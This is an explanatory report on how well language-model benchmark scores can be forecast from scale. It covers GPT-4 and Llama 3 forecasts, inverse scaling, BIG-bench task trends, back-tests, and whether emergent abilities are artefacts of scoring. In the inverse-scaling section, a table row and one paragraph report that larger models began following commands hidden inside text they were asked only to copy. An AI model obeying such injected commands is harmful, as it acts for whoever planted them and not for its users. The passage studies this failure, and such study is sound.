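OpenAI made two kinds of forecast for GPT-4. One, made shortly after training began, predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was a power law in compute plus a constant floor, L(C) = a·C^b + c, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model writes a short Python function from a description. Automatic tests then check whether the function works. If a developer samples many attempts at one problem, the share that passes is the pass rate. OpenAI fitted this relationship to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

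-E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(-k)

E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. The curve has the same form as the one Krajewski's team later fitted to benchmark accuracy, except that OpenAI took the logarithm for each problem before averaging.

Hard problems dominate the average of the logarithms of pass rates. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of only 3%. An improvement from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 counts as much as an improvement from 10% to 100%, so a forecaster can see progress on problems that an ordinary score would record as failures.

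The method still needs some successes to fit, so OpenAI limited it to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, and left out the 15 hardest. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It gave no error figures and did not report a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67.0%.

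OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, using only information available before it began, which protects against choosing the curve after seeing the result. But the register was internal, and the public learned of the forecasts in March 2023, together with the results. The success is also limited as evidence because OpenAI deliberately excluded tasks that small models never solve, however often they try, and abrupt improvements would be hardest to foresee on those tasks.

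### Meta's forecast for ARC Challenge

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast of ARC Challenge accuracy for a 405-billion-parameter model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In the first step, Meta trained small models with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and found the best split of compute between model size and training data at each budget. It then fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of compute to the negative log-likelihood of the benchmark's correct answers. In the second step, it fitted a sigmoid that converts this negative log-likelihood to accuracy.

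Meta described the forecast as quite accurate over four orders of magnitude and wrote that it only slightly underestimated the final performance, but gave no figure for the error. Meta showed a forecast for only one benchmark, ARC Challenge.

The second step required much less extrapolation than the first. Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the sigmoid, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The fit therefore included data from well above 10^22 FLOP, although Llama 2 had been trained on a different mixture of text and used a different tokenizer. The older models probably helped a great deal, since they showed how accuracy behaves at penalties that the small models could not reach. A developer attempting a new kind of task may have no such models to use.

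The target was also near the top of its range. The fine-tuned version of the 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9%, so a sigmoid that levels off just below 100% could not miss by much. Accuracy on ARC Challenge can be harder to forecast when scores are lower. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports attempts to extrapolate it during the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A sigmoid in the number of training steps had a typical error of 7 points, a curve based on loss had one of 13, and a curve based on a substitute measure, selected for the task, had one of 2. On ARC Easy, the easier half of the same collection, the loss-based curve was almost exact and the curve based on the substitute measure was off by 5 points. A method's success on one test is therefore poor evidence that it will work on another, even a closely related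 one.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

All these forecasts assume that accuracy rises with scale, but on some tasks it falls, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. The organisers received 99 submissions, tested them on several series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and gave prizes to 11. Entrants could try their tasks on GPT-3, but the organisers held back other series so that nobody could tailor a task to the quirks of one developer's models.

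Most of the winning tasks are easy for people. In Memo Trap, for example, the model is asked for a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder" anyway. In NeQA, the entrants inserted "not" into ordinary quiz questions, which reverses the right answer. Small models guessed, while larger ones confidently answered as if the "not" weren't there.

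Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on the 11 tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then recovered on six tasks (the U shape in the title), kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. The table also gives the GPT-4 results that McKenzie's team and OpenAI reported.

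| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, as size grows | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Falls, then recovers | 100% |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Falls, then recovers | No result |
| Modus Tollens | Accept “if P then Q; not Q; so not P” | Recovers, but ends below the smallest model | Near-perfect |
| NeQA | Notice a “not” in a question | Recovers, but ends below the smallest model | No result |
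| Memo Trap | End a familiar phrase differently | Recovers, but ends below the smallest model | Below chance |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its errors | Recovers, but ends below the smallest model | No result |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Rises | Near-perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the information that is new | Falls | Good |
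| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Falls | Mixed |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning given to a symbol | Falls | No result |
| Prompt Injection | Treat a command inside a text as text | Gets worse | No result |

Counting six recoveries is generous, because the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on four of those tasks, as McKenzie and colleagues pointed out. Wei and colleagues cautioned that a U-shaped curve does not mean a model has solved the task. The PaLM results do show that the direction of a trend can change quickly. The contest's models spanned about five orders of magnitude of compute, and less than one more was enough to reverse several of the trends.

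Wei's team suggested that each task contains an easier task that distracts the model from the intended one. In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt shows ten example bets and asks whether each was a good decision. In all ten, the good bets won and the bad ones lost, but the final bet is a bad one that wins. A small model can't follow the examples and guesses. A medium-sized model learns the simple pattern that winners are good bets, and gets the final question wrong. A large enough model works out the odds. This account fits such tasks well, but it is less clear when a model should stop preferring a phrase it has read thousands of times, as in Memo Trap, on which GPT-4 still did badly.

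Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. On Prompt Injection, which was scored by loss instead of accuracy, many model series improved until about 10^21 FLOP and then declined. Small models could not copy the text as instructed. Larger ones could, but still larger ones began following the commands hidden in it.

Many of these trends depended on the format of the prompt. Adding one solved example made the accuracy curve U-shaped or flat on the four tasks where PaLM had still been getting worse with size. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, PaLM was almost perfect on Modus Tollens at every size. A forecast of falling accuracy on these tasks would therefore have applied only to prompts without a solved example.

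OpenAI used the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. Accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly. McKenzie's team questioned whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series, because much besides scale may have changed. The earlier trend did not hold for GPT-4, but we can't tell from this result whether scale was the reason.

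Researchers have since found more inverse trends. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 standard benchmark questions on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. They make up 3.9% of the science and mathematics questions from MMLU and 11.3% of the questions from BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test in SuperGLUE. Some of these results may be due to chance, since a search through many questions will find a few that favour small models. But the pattern appeared in four model families, including Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. A benchmark average can therefore rise smoothly with model size while accuracy on some of its questions falls. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy falls when a trained model uses more compute to reason for longer before answering.

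### Where the 2020 benchmarks stand

Within four years, some of the benchmarks that Finnveden extrapolated no longer distinguished the best models from one another. In the comparison that Meta published in July 2024, Llama 3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 all scored between 96.4% and 96.9% on ARC Challenge. Later models could gain only about three more points, and wrong answer keys may account for part of that gap. ARC Challenge was the only test in Meta's comparison that Finnveden's average had included. The others were newer or covered different skills, such as competition mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. The 2026 studies of OLMo-3-7B and of BoolQ instead used the old tests to compare forecasting methods and to find questions that larger models get wrong.

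Finnveden forecast that near-optimal scores would require about three to six orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used. GPT-4, by Epoch's estimate, used 1.8 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, and the largest Llama 3 model used 2.1. If the maximum on each test is 100%, GPT-4's normalised scores were 0.95 on ARC Challenge, 0.94 on HellaSwag, 0.81 on DROP and 0.75 on WinoGrande. They average 0.86, compared with 0.50 for GPT-3.

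Two of the four tests approached their ceilings sooner than Finnveden forecast for the benchmarks as a whole, while the other two were still some distance below theirs in 2023. Better methods could explain most of the difference. Finnveden separately allowed for such methods to reduce the compute needed roughly tenfold. With that reduction, GPT-4's compute would be equivalent to about 600 times GPT-3's, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, which is close to the bottom of his range. The upper part of the range now looks too cautious for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Four tests are too few to judge the forecast for all eleven families, especially as arithmetic and scrambling are again missing.

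Developers also used the compute differently than Finnveden had expected. He converted a thousandfold increase in compute into 53 times GPT-3's parameters and 19 times its tokens. The largest Llama 3 model has only 2.3 times GPT-3's parameters, but Meta trained it on 52 times as many tokens. Finnveden had worried that data might run short, but the number of parameters grew more slowly than the amount of data.

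Fine-tuning after the main training run also changed what the scores mean. GPT-4's 96.3% on ARC Challenge came from the base model with 25 solved examples in the prompt, the kind of test Finnveden set out to forecast. Llama 3's 96.9% came from a fine-tuned model with no examples in the prompt.

Exposure to test material also complicates these comparisons, because questions from public benchmarks circulate on the web. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left that benchmark out of its results. To measure the effect of exposure to similar questions, Meta added the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, near the end of training. The score of its 8-billion-parameter model on separate GSM8K questions rose by 24.0%, while its 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. A change in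 the data can therefore alter the slope of an accuracy trend even when compute hardly changes.

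## Back-tests over many models and hundreds of tasks

Testing forecasts against later models is slow and covers few benchmarks. Finnveden could compare forecasts with GPT-4's results on only four benchmarks. A back-test uses existing models and produces many more results. The forecaster sets aside the largest or newest models, fits a curve to the rest, extends it to the held-out models and measures the error.

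*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a back-test that also measures how forecast error depends on the compute gap between the fitted models and the target. The team fitted a curve to every model below a compute cap, recorded the error at a chosen target model, and repeated this with other caps. On the benchmark it tested, forecasts were useful if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. When only smaller models were available, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

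A back-test is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, because the researcher can usually see the held-out scores while choosing which curve to fit. But with hundreds of tasks, the researcher can estimate how often extrapolation fails and identify the tasks where it does.

### How BIG-bench sorted its tasks

Much of the data comes from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 authors from 132 institutions released in 2022. They tested models from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters and proposed two measures of how a task's score changes with model size. "Linearity" is high when the score improves reliably with size, and "breakthroughness" is high when models learn the task only beyond some critical size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas, for scores y_1, y_2 and so on in order of model size:

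linearity = I / root mean square of the steps (y_(i+1) - y_i)

breakthroughness = I / root median square of the same steps

I is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest score came from a smaller model than the lowest. The only difference is that one measure uses the mean of the squared steps and the other uses the median. One huge step raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median.

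If five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, every step is 10 points and the total gain is 40, so both measures equal 4. If the scores are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50 instead, the total gain is the same, but linearity falls to 2.2 and breakthroughness rises to 40. However, a little noise can change breakthroughness a lot. With scores of 10, 13, 10, 13 and 50, which could be the same trend with some noise added, it drops to 13.

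According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of BIG-bench's contributors, models improved gradually on tasks that needed a lot of knowledge or memorisation. Breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or components, or with brittle scoring rules, which give no credit for a near miss. Tasks with high linearity included linguistic mappings, such as turning a verb into its past tense, and factual questions drawn from Wikidata. Modified arithmetic, in which the model has to infer a changed rule of arithmetic from examples, had high breakthroughness.

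The division is less tidy in other models. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) applies both measures to OPT, a series of models from Meta with up to 175 billion parameters. The team found that the formulas alone did not identify the trends well enough, so it also checked the curves by hand and settled on 12 linear and 6 breakthrough tasks, all multiple-choice. The linear tasks included working out dates, parsing sentences of made-up words, and spotting figures of speech. The breakthrough tasks included matching Swahili proverbs to English ones, choosing the right description of a line of code, interpreting indirect replies, and answering questions about human organs and senses. The questions about organs and senses look like a test of knowledge, and working out a date takes several steps, so the general rule would have put both tasks in the wrong group.

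The labels also change with the models. Other researchers compiled a list by hand of tasks on which models improved suddenly, drawing mostly on GPT-3 and two series of Google models. Their list includes figures of speech but omits organs and indirect replies, on which those models improved smoothly. A task's label is therefore a poor guide to how the next series of models will improve on it.

The OPT models can also be used to test the assumption Finnveden called crucial, that models with equal loss are equally good at tasks. The team tested partly trained versions of each model on 74 BIG-bench tasks. Small and large models with the same loss had about the same average accuracy. Accuracy on the six breakthrough tasks seemed to jump when the team compared only finished models, but it improved fairly smoothly during training. These results support the assumption for averages within one series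 trained on one mixture of text, though scores on single tasks fluctuated a lot.

### The argument that progress is unpredictable

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, tests whether tasks that improve quickly between a small and a medium model also improve quickly between the medium and a large one. They should if some tasks are easy for models to learn and others hard. The essay compares the two gains for DeepMind's Gopher, using the 7-billion-parameter model as the medium one and the 280-billion-parameter model as the large one. The correlation between the gains across BIG-bench tasks was about zero.

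The correlation between a task's successive gains was also about zero for the subjects in MMLU and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, a task's gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in its gain from 62 to 540 billion. Converting Gopher's scores to log-odds made no difference. The author concluded that recent improvement on a task did not help predict how much the next model would improve, and compared this to company profits, where fast past growth is a weak predictor of future growth.

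Commenters replied that the scores were too noisy. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. The author answered that noise should make the correlation negative, not zero. The medium model's score counts towards the first gain and against the second, so if that model scores 3 points too high by chance, the first gain looks 3 points too large and the second 3 points too small.

That is correct, but it also means that a zero correlation is compatible with real differences between tasks. Suppose each task has a true gain that is the same in both steps, and true gains vary across tasks with standard deviation τ. Add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The expected correlation is then

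(τ² - σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

The correlation is 1 with no noise and -0.5 with only noise. It is zero when τ and σ are equal, for example when true gains and noise both vary by 5 points. One commenter reasoned that since pure noise gives a negative correlation, a correlation of zero means there was some signal to offset it.

The two effects don't have to cancel exactly for the correlation to look like zero. With about 60 tasks, chance alone moves a correlation by roughly 0.13, so a true value of 0.2 could easily look like zero. The PaLM result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. The author thought it unlikely that the effects would cancel every time, but the comparisons share many tasks and models, so they are not independent confirmations.

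S-curves also weaken the correlation, because accuracy on a task may level off soon after a steep rise or rise steeply after barely changing. On MMLU, the smaller models scored close to chance. A commenter tried to predict the largest Chinchilla model's score on each subject from the three smaller models' scores and could explain only 8% of the variation, which is unsurprising if the smaller models' scores were mostly luck.

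A more basic problem is that the test measures whether a forecaster can tell which tasks will gain more than others, rather than how large the forecasting errors are. Suppose every task gains 20 points with each new model, give or take 3 points by chance. The correlation between successive gains would be negative, yet a forecast of 20 points would be close on every task. Measuring forecasting errors requires making forecasts and comparing them with actual scores, preferably with more than three models per curve.

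### Epoch AI's back-test

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) back-tests benchmark forecasts on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. Like Finnveden, Epoch estimated each model's loss from a scaling law and converted it to "scaled compute", the compute that an efficiently trained model would need to reach that loss. It then fitted sigmoids to the weaker models' benchmark scores and tested the fits on the stronger models.

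For aggregate scores, the mean absolute error was 6 percentage points when predicting across one order of magnitude, and it grew gradually with distance. For comparison, the average normalised score on Finnveden's four tests rose by about 20 points per order of magnitude between GPT-3 and GPT-4. An error of 6 points would be a little under a third of that gain, so the forecast is useful but far from exact.

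Single tasks were harder to predict. Epoch AI predicted over half of them with less than 10% error, and did clearly better than chance or a baseline that used each task's average score. But a minority had much larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks, where accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. Some curves did not look like sigmoids. Epoch's plots of single tasks suggest why earlier analyses had found no pattern, since any three models can look random even when a trend is visible across many, as it often is.

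One reason averaging helps is that independent errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 23 tasks each miss by about 10 points, and the errors are unrelated, the forecast of their average misses by about 2. Epoch's error on aggregates was larger than that, presumably because some errors are shared. For instance, a model with unusually good training data will score above the forecast curves on most tasks.

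Second, average accuracy can rise smoothly even when accuracy on every task jumps. Suppose accuracy on each of 20 tasks jumps from 0 to 100% at some critical amount of compute, and these critical amounts are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude. The average then rises steadily by about 25 percentage points per order of magnitude, and a forecaster could extrapolate it without knowing which task would jump next. This works only if the jumps are spread out, unlike those on GPT-3's ten arithmetic tests.

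Epoch AI also found that its method needs some progress to be visible already. While accuracy is near its floor, very different forecasts fit the data equally well. For example, two sigmoids can both give 1.8% accuracy at 10^22 FLOP, even though one reaches its midpoint at 10^23 FLOP and the other, which is half as steep, reaches its midpoint at 10^24.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Steeper curve | Shallower curve |
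|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| 10^22 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10^23 | 50% | 12% |
| 10^24 | 98% | 50% |

On a test of 500 questions, the two curves differ by about one correct answer at 10^21 FLOP and by none at 10^22. No forecaster could use those scores to tell the curves apart, but at 10^23 FLOP they are 38 points apart. Once a model scores 20 or 30%, forecasters can measure the slope, and the range of plausible curves is much narrower.

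### The forecast of 80% on BIG-bench

Epoch AI also made a forecast that researchers can test on later models. If trends continued, models would pass 80% on BIG-bench, which Epoch AI treated as human-level performance, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute. It gave about a 90% chance that they would do so by 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch plotted the aggregate score on BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 BIG-Bench tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection criteria, one of which excluded every task on which the best reported model had already beaten the average human rater. GPT-3 and PaLM could not beat that average on the remaining tasks when asked directly. The scores do not start from zero, because guessing already does fairly well. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another 5 have at most five.

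Models passed 80% on BIG-Bench Hard with less compute than Epoch's central estimate. Meta reported 81.6% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and 85.9% for the 405-billion-parameter one, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model therefore passed 80% with roughly a tenth of the forecast compute. By the Chinchilla law, both models used their compute fairly efficiently, so converting to scaled compute hardly changes the comparison.

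But Meta's prompts contained three solved examples with the reasoning written out, which leads the model to reason in writing before it answers. Most of the BIG-bench results from 2022 came from models that answered directly. Reasoning first helps a lot on these tasks, many of which involve several steps. Google reported that PaLM 2 scored 65.7% when it answered directly and 78.1% when it reasoned first. That 12-point gain is twice Epoch's mean error for an order of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI notes in its description of the benchmark that improvements on it often go along with better use of intermediate steps.

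The forecast was too cautious about when models would reach 80% by any method, but it may have been about right for direct answers. According to the leaked figures, PaLM 2 used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves almost one order of magnitude of compute in which to gain the remaining 14 points. The forecast for direct answers is hard to check because developers mostly stopped reporting them on this benchmark. Exposure to the test questions may also have raised some later scores.

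### Filling gaps and extrapolating

*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) treats BIG-bench results as a large table with missing entries. The data consist of 56,143 results from 51 models in six families, on 313 tasks and subtasks. Each record lists the model family, number of parameters, task, number of solved examples in the prompt, and score. The team hid some of the records, trained a small neural network on the rest, and used it to predict the hidden scores.

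How well this worked depended on which records the team hid. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, which weigh large misses more heavily than Epoch's mean absolute error does.

| Hidden records | Error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Random single records | 5.0 | 95% |
| A family on a task with one number of examples, at all sizes | 5.6 | 94% |
| One model on a task, with any number of examples | 6.2 | 93% |
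| A whole family on a task | 7.4 | 89% |
| A group of families on a group of tasks | 8.4 | 86% |
| All prompts with three examples | 6.2 | 93% |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 13.1 | 70% |
| The largest PaLM model | 27.1 | 15% |

A randomly missing score is easy to predict because the training data nearly always includes closely related scores. If the missing record is a GPT-3 model's score on a mathematics task with two solved examples, the data probably includes the same model's scores on that task with one and three. It may also include scores from the next smaller and next larger models. Hiding all of a model's results on a task removes its scores with other numbers of examples, and hiding the whole family's results also removes the scores of the neighbouring sizes. Even then, the data includes that family's results on other tasks and other families' results on this one. *Anticipatory Evaluation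 of Language Models* (2025) notes that this kind of prediction assumes that some results are already available, the tasks stay the same, and the known results overlap with the missing ones.

None of this holds for a model larger than any in the data. The network has no results from that model or any larger one, so it has to extrapolate rather than interpolate. With the largest PaLM model hidden, the network did only slightly better than a baseline that predicted that model's actual average score for every task.

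The largest PaLM model used about 9 times the compute of the next largest, which was not an unusually large gap, since the largest GPT-3 model used about 14 times. But the network had only two smaller PaLM models to learn from, compared with seven for GPT-3, and the largest PaLM was the strongest model in the collection on many tasks. Ye and colleagues link the failure to the difficulty of predicting sudden improvements and to overfitting, in which the network learned details of the smaller models that did not carry over. The error fell from 27.1 to 19.2 points when they used a tenth of PaLM's results only to choose the network's settings, and to 16.7 when they also trained the network on those results.

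The PaLM result is therefore a worst case as well as a warning. Nothing in a flexible network makes it continue an S-curve, and this one was given the number of parameters but not the amount of training data. Epoch's sigmoids had few constants to fit and accounted for training data. Their 6-point error was also for averages, whereas Ye's team predicted single tasks. The two results are compatible, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the method rather than from averaging.

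The same study shows how filling in missing records can make sudden improvements look predictable. When the team hid random records, the network explained 94% of the variation on tasks known for sudden improvement and 95% on the others. Modified arithmetic, one of BIG-bench's clearest breakthroughs, was among the five most predictable tasks, probably because, as Ye and colleagues suggest, records from other models or prompts showed the jump. When the team instead hid a model family's results on a task, the network sometimes predicted jumps that never happened.

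BIG-Bench Hard was a poor stand-in for BIG-bench as a whole. A carefully selected set of 8 tasks and random sets of 16 were each as informative about the remaining tasks as the 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and subtasks that the team used. An accurate forecast for BIG-Bench Hard, whose makers were looking for hard tasks, may not hold for the full collection.

Predicting missing benchmark scores from known ones still works on recent models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences between models across benchmarks, and used this to predict hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. This error is close to the noise in the data, since a change in testing software alone can move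 a score by more than 5 points.

A stricter test on 27 newly released models used only data from before each release plus five of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points. Because the method needs scores from a trained model, it can save a developer from running dozens of benchmarks but cannot replace a forecast made before training.

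## How scoring rules affect what can be forecast

Some tasks may be hard to forecast partly because of how benchmarks score them. A language model outputs probabilities, which tend to change gradually as models grow. The benchmark converts them into right and wrong answers, and this conversion can turn a gradual change into a jump or hide it in noise.

### Abilities that only large models seem to have

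*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On tasks that test such an ability, accuracy stays near the level of guessing up to some critical scale, then rises well above it. The paper lists examples from earlier papers, with the scale at which each ability appeared.

| Ability | Models | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
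|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| WiC, a test of word senses | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The critical scale depends on the model series as well as the task. On BIG-bench's arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above the floor at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but Google's LaMDA series needed about 10^23. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model, both bigger, did not. A flat trend can also be misleading. After GPT-3 failed at WiC, Brown's team suggested that the architecture might be at fault, but PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had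 proposed.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also considered whether the scoring was responsible for this. On six BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA's cross-entropy loss on the correct answer fell with scale even while accuracy stayed near chance, so the small models were improving in a way that accuracy did not capture.

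*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* suggests that all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the jumps in accuracy. The falling cross-entropy loss did not indicate when accuracy would start to rise. Three tasks with written answers still improved abruptly under metrics that give partial credit. Many of the other examples were multiple-choice tests, where the model does not have to write a long answer without a mistake.

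### Answers that must match exactly

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the choice of metric may create many of these jumps. Their argument starts with models that get steadily better at predicting each token of a correct answer. If the penalty per token falls as a power law in model size, the probability of the correct token, e^(-penalty), rises smoothly towards 1. Exact-match scoring gives credit only when every token is right. Suppose an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then

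accuracy = p^k = e^(-k × penalty)

| Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens out of 5 | All 5 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% | 35% |

The average number of wrong tokens falls by one from each row to the next, while the share of five-token answers that are fully right rises by 3, 14 and then 42 percentage points. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the last model was a breakthrough.

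Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At a per-token accuracy of 0.3, about one answer in 400 is fully correct. A 100-question test would have a 78% chance of recording no correct answers, while a 10,000-question test would record about 24.

The formula also suggests a way to forecast such tasks. Taking logarithms gives -log(accuracy) = k × penalty, so if the penalty follows a power law in compute, so does -log(accuracy). Krajewski's team fitted this form to benchmark accuracy, and OpenAI fitted it to coding problems. A longer answer multiplies the curve by a constant but does not change the exponent. If the assumptions held, exact matching would therefore not make forecasting much harder for someone who could measure very low accuracies.

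But tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. For example, a missed carry can make the next digit wrong too. Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions, and gets each token right with probability 0.4 on the other half. Its average per-token accuracy is 0.7, so the formula predicts that 17% of its answers will be fully correct, but the true figure is just over 50%.

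### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

To test the argument, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave models from the GPT-3 family two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy jumped on the longer answers. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the models improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from the formula.

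These tests are less conclusive than they seem because OpenAI offered access to only four model sizes at the time: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Four points can look smooth even if performance jumps somewhere in the 26-fold gap between the two largest models.

Brown's original results include a 13-billion-parameter model inside that gap, and exact matching doesn't explain its jump in two-digit addition. The answers have at most three digits, and one token often covers several digits, so each answer has few tokens whose errors could compound. Even if every answer had three independent tokens, the accuracy per token would have risen from 0.45 at 2.7 billion parameters to 0.49 at 6.7 billion and 0.82 at 13 billion.

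The formula also doesn't easily explain why longer sums were so much harder. The largest GPT-3 model got 80.4% of three-digit sums right. It should have got about 65% of four-digit sums right if they took twice as many tokens and each token were no harder to get right, but it got only 25.5%. Accuracy per token must have fallen as the numbers got longer, or the errors must have compounded in some other way.

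The team also looked at BIG-bench tasks that Wei had labelled as emergent by hand. Two of the collection's 39 metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the labelled cases. This suggests that the choice of metric contributes to apparent emergence, but it's hard to tell how strongly without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. Some jumps will also appear by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations to search.

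A more direct test used LaMDA's published outputs. The team took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability given to each option and its ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others).

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that researchers can create jumps on purpose by changing the scoring rule. Small networks trained to classify handwritten characters improved smoothly with size when scored on one image at a time. When scored as correct only if they classified every image in a sequence correctly, the same kind of networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

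These results seem to conflict with Wei's finding that some jumps remain under partial credit. One explanation is that the partial-credit metrics were themselves abrupt. BLEU, for example, multiplies together the matches for sequences of one, two, three and four words. A perfect three-word answer contains no four-word sequence, so its standard BLEU score is zero. In simulations, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, another measure of overlap, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. The fact that a jump remains under BLEU is therefore weak evidence that it is real.

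The team did not claim that every jump is an artefact. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* report abrupt patterns that persist under continuous metrics.

### Multiple-choice questions

The wrong options make accuracy on multiple-choice questions hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) traced the steps that turn a model's raw output into an accuracy score.

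The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct option, which is the penalty with its sign reversed. Exponentiating it gives a probability. At this point, the model is still spreading its probability over all possible text, most of which is not among the options. The next step restricts it to the options:

share of correct option = P(correct) / sum of P over all options

The model's answer is the option with the largest share, and accuracy is 1 if that is the correct one and 0 otherwise.

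The table shows invented figures for a question with two options, answered by a smaller and a larger model.

| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of correct option | -3.00 | -2.30 |
| Probability of correct option | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability of rival option | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Share of correct option | 56% | 45% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
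| Answer | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that the smaller model did, but it gives a wrong option three times the probability, so its answer is now wrong. A forecast based only on the correct option's probability would still show clear progress.

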